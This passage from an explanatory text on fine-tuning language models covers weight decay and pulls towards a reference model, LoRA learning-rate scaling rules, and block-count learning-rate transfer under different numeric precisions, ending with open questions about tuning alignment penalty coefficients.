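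Papers also use different names for the two versions. Kosson and colleagues call the original "independent" weight decay. Chickering and colleagues call the original "decoupled" and PyTorch's version "coupled", although both versions keep the decay separate from the gradient that Adam normalizes.

### From weight decay to a pull towards the reference model

The moving-average algebra still works for a penalty that pulls weights towards the reference model instead of zero, if w stands for the difference between a weight and its reference value. That difference is then an average of recent values of −u/λ. Since u is at most about 1 in magnitude, no weight can settle much further than 1/λ from where it started.

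Under μP, hidden and output weights should move by about 1/n, so their λ would have to grow in proportion to width, while the λ for input weights would stay constant. These factors differ from the ones derived earlier for a penalty inside the loss, because in that case Adam normalizes the penalty's gradient together with the rest of the gradient. None of the studies discussed here tested either set of factors on an alignment penalty.

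The experiments on weight decay are a poor substitute for such a test. Kosson and colleagues argue that weight decay acts mainly as a second learning rate in deep networks. When a normalization layer follows a weight matrix, shrinking the whole matrix hardly changes the network's function but makes later steps larger relative to the weights. A pull towards the reference model, by contrast, undoes some of what the model learned in fine-tuning. A value of λ that keeps relative steps equal across widths may therefore not preserve refusals equally well.

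Fine-tuning is also usually too short for weights to settle. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, the timescale is a million steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, weight decay would shrink the weights by only 0.1%, and a pull of the same strength towards the reference model would have an equally small effect. A timescale of 1,000 steps would require λ = 100.

### How LoRA changes the encoding

LoRA writes a weight matrix as W₀ + αBA, where W₀ holds the frozen pretrained weights, α is a fixed scaling factor, B is n × r, and A is r × n. With a width n of 4,096 and a rank r of 16, a developer trains about 131,000 numbers per matrix instead of 16.8 million. This restricts changes to rank 16 or less and represents each one as a product of two matrices. As with the rescaled neuron, doubling B and halving A leaves the model unchanged but alters the next training step.

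Ordinary weight decay on LoRA's matrices also acts as a simple alignment penalty. The model equals the reference model when BA is zero, so shrinking A and B pulls it back towards the reference. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, each step of decay multiplies BA by (1 − ηλ)², so the penalty's strength changes whenever the learning rate does.

### Learning rates for LoRA

The best learning rate for LoRA depends on the rank, the scaling factor and the initialization. One of the two matrices in the update BA starts at zero, so that the update is zero at first, and the other usually starts at random. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) works out how the learning rate should change with these choices, in a theory called maximal-update adaptation. The aim, as in μP, is for each step to change a layer's output by an amount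 that neither grows nor vanishes as width increases, but here the rank increases too.

If A starts at random and B at zero, a step moves every entry of both matrices by about η, the learning rate. The changes in A line up with the n inputs, so each of A's r outputs changes by about ηn. B's entries have also grown to about η, and their effects add up over the r outputs. The layer's output therefore changes by about

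α · r · η · ηn = α·r·n·η².

Setting this to 1 gives η = 1/√(αrn). With α = 1, quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate, but with α = 1/r the rank cancels, leaving η = 1/√n.

If B starts at random and A at zero, A's outputs again change by about ηn. B's starting entries have random signs and a size of about 1/√r, so a sum of r of them has a size of about 1. With α = 1, the output changes by about ηn, so at every rank the best learning rate is proportional to 1/n, as it is for full fine-tuning.

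| Matrix that starts at random | Scaling factor α | Best η proportional to | Rank × 4 | Width × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/√(nr) | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 |
| A | 1/√r | 1/(√n · r^(1/4)) | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 2 |
| A | 1/r | 1/√n | unchanged | ÷ 2 |
| B | 1 | 1/n | unchanged | ÷ 4 |
| None (full fine-tuning) | none | 1/n | not applicable | ÷ 4 |

Experiments on Llama-3.2-1B followed these patterns. With a random B and α = 1, the best learning rate was about the same at every rank and matched the best rate for full fine-tuning. A developer can therefore tune the learning rate with LoRA, using less compute, and reuse it for full fine-tuning. With a random A and α = 1/r, the best rate also barely changed with rank, but it was more than ten times higher, and training diverged at slightly higher rates. Chen and colleagues report that the rules also held for vision, image generation and reinforcement learning.

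The theory covers only a fixed number of steps on a single example, with one LoRA layer being trained and an optimizer that uses just the sign of each gradient. It also gives only how the best learning rate scales with width, not its value. Two methods whose best learning rates both fall as 1/n could still differ tenfold at every width, so the evidence that the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning match comes from the experiments.

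### Transfer across trained blocks

μP saves compute by tuning on a narrower version of the model, but a pretrained model can't be narrowed for this purpose. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) varies the number of trained blocks instead. A block is one of the repeated units in a transformer, usually an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network. The paper's method, TipSweep, finds the best learning rate for the last block with everything else frozen, then converts it to a rate for the whole model.

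The conversion depends on numerical precision. If the program accumulates updates in 32-bit numbers, the best rate for k blocks is proportional to 1/k. If it applies them directly to weights stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the best rate is proportional to 1/√k. For example, if the best rate for one block is 0.00016, the best rate for 16 blocks would be 0.00001 with 32-bit accumulation and 0.00004 with bfloat16. Using the wrong rule would make the rate four times too high or too low.

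Chen and colleagues explain the first rule by assuming that a step at the best learning rate reduces the loss by about the same amount however many blocks are trained. Each block contributes about equally, so the reduction is proportional to k·η, and η must fall as 1/k.

Rounding changes the 1/k rule for bfloat16. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.01 has no effect. A step that small changes only weights close to zero, where neighbouring numbers are closer together. The share of weights that move is roughly proportional to η, which makes the reduction in loss proportional to k·η² and the best rate proportional to 1/√k. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities set by the distance to each neighbour, preserves small updates on average and should restore the 1/k rule.

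Both rules fitted the measurements for supervised fine-tuning and DPO on models with one to seven billion parameters, and they extended to reinforcement learning on an eight-billion-parameter model. The frozen blocks always give the same outputs for the same text, so a program can compute those outputs once and store them. For Llama-2-7B, this cut the computation for trying 16 learning rates and completing a full training run by a factor of about eight.

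Rounding can also cancel the effect of a weight penalty. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.999999 at every step, but neighbouring bfloat16 numbers differ by at least 0.4%, so rounding to the nearest value leaves the weight unchanged. Even with λ = 100, a penalty that pulls weights towards their reference values would move a weight that had drifted by 0.001 only 0.000001 per step, which is too little to change a stored weight of 0.01. A value of λ that works with 32-bit accumulation could therefore have no effect without it.

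### Learning rates and penalty coefficients

The fine-tuning rules for LoRA and for trained blocks cover the learning rate, but not the β of a KL penalty or the λ of a pull towards the reference model. TipSweep also defines the best learning rate as the one with the lowest training loss, the measure that led *Tensor Programs V* to warn about small datasets. A learning rate chosen this way may fit the new task well and still cause more forgetting than a lower one.

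These studies test the learning rate with a predicted scaling rule and a sweep at each size. No study discussed here tests an alignment penalty's coefficient as thoroughly. Rafailov and colleagues came closest by sweeping β in DPO at three model sizes, but they were studying over-optimization, not transfer. Chen, Xiao and colleagues reused a KL coefficient at a larger size with some success, as did Kaczér and colleagues, but neither group tested a scaling rule for it.

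TipSweep's shortcut could greatly reduce the compute needed for a proper test. If only the last block is trained, the fine-tuned model and the reference model share all their earlier blocks, so a KL penalty needs only one extra pass through the last block and the output layer. A developer could try many values of β this way, then check a few of them with 2, 4 and 8 blocks trained. The best β might still change with the number of trained blocks, because a model that can change only its last block may gain less reward per nat of KL divergence.
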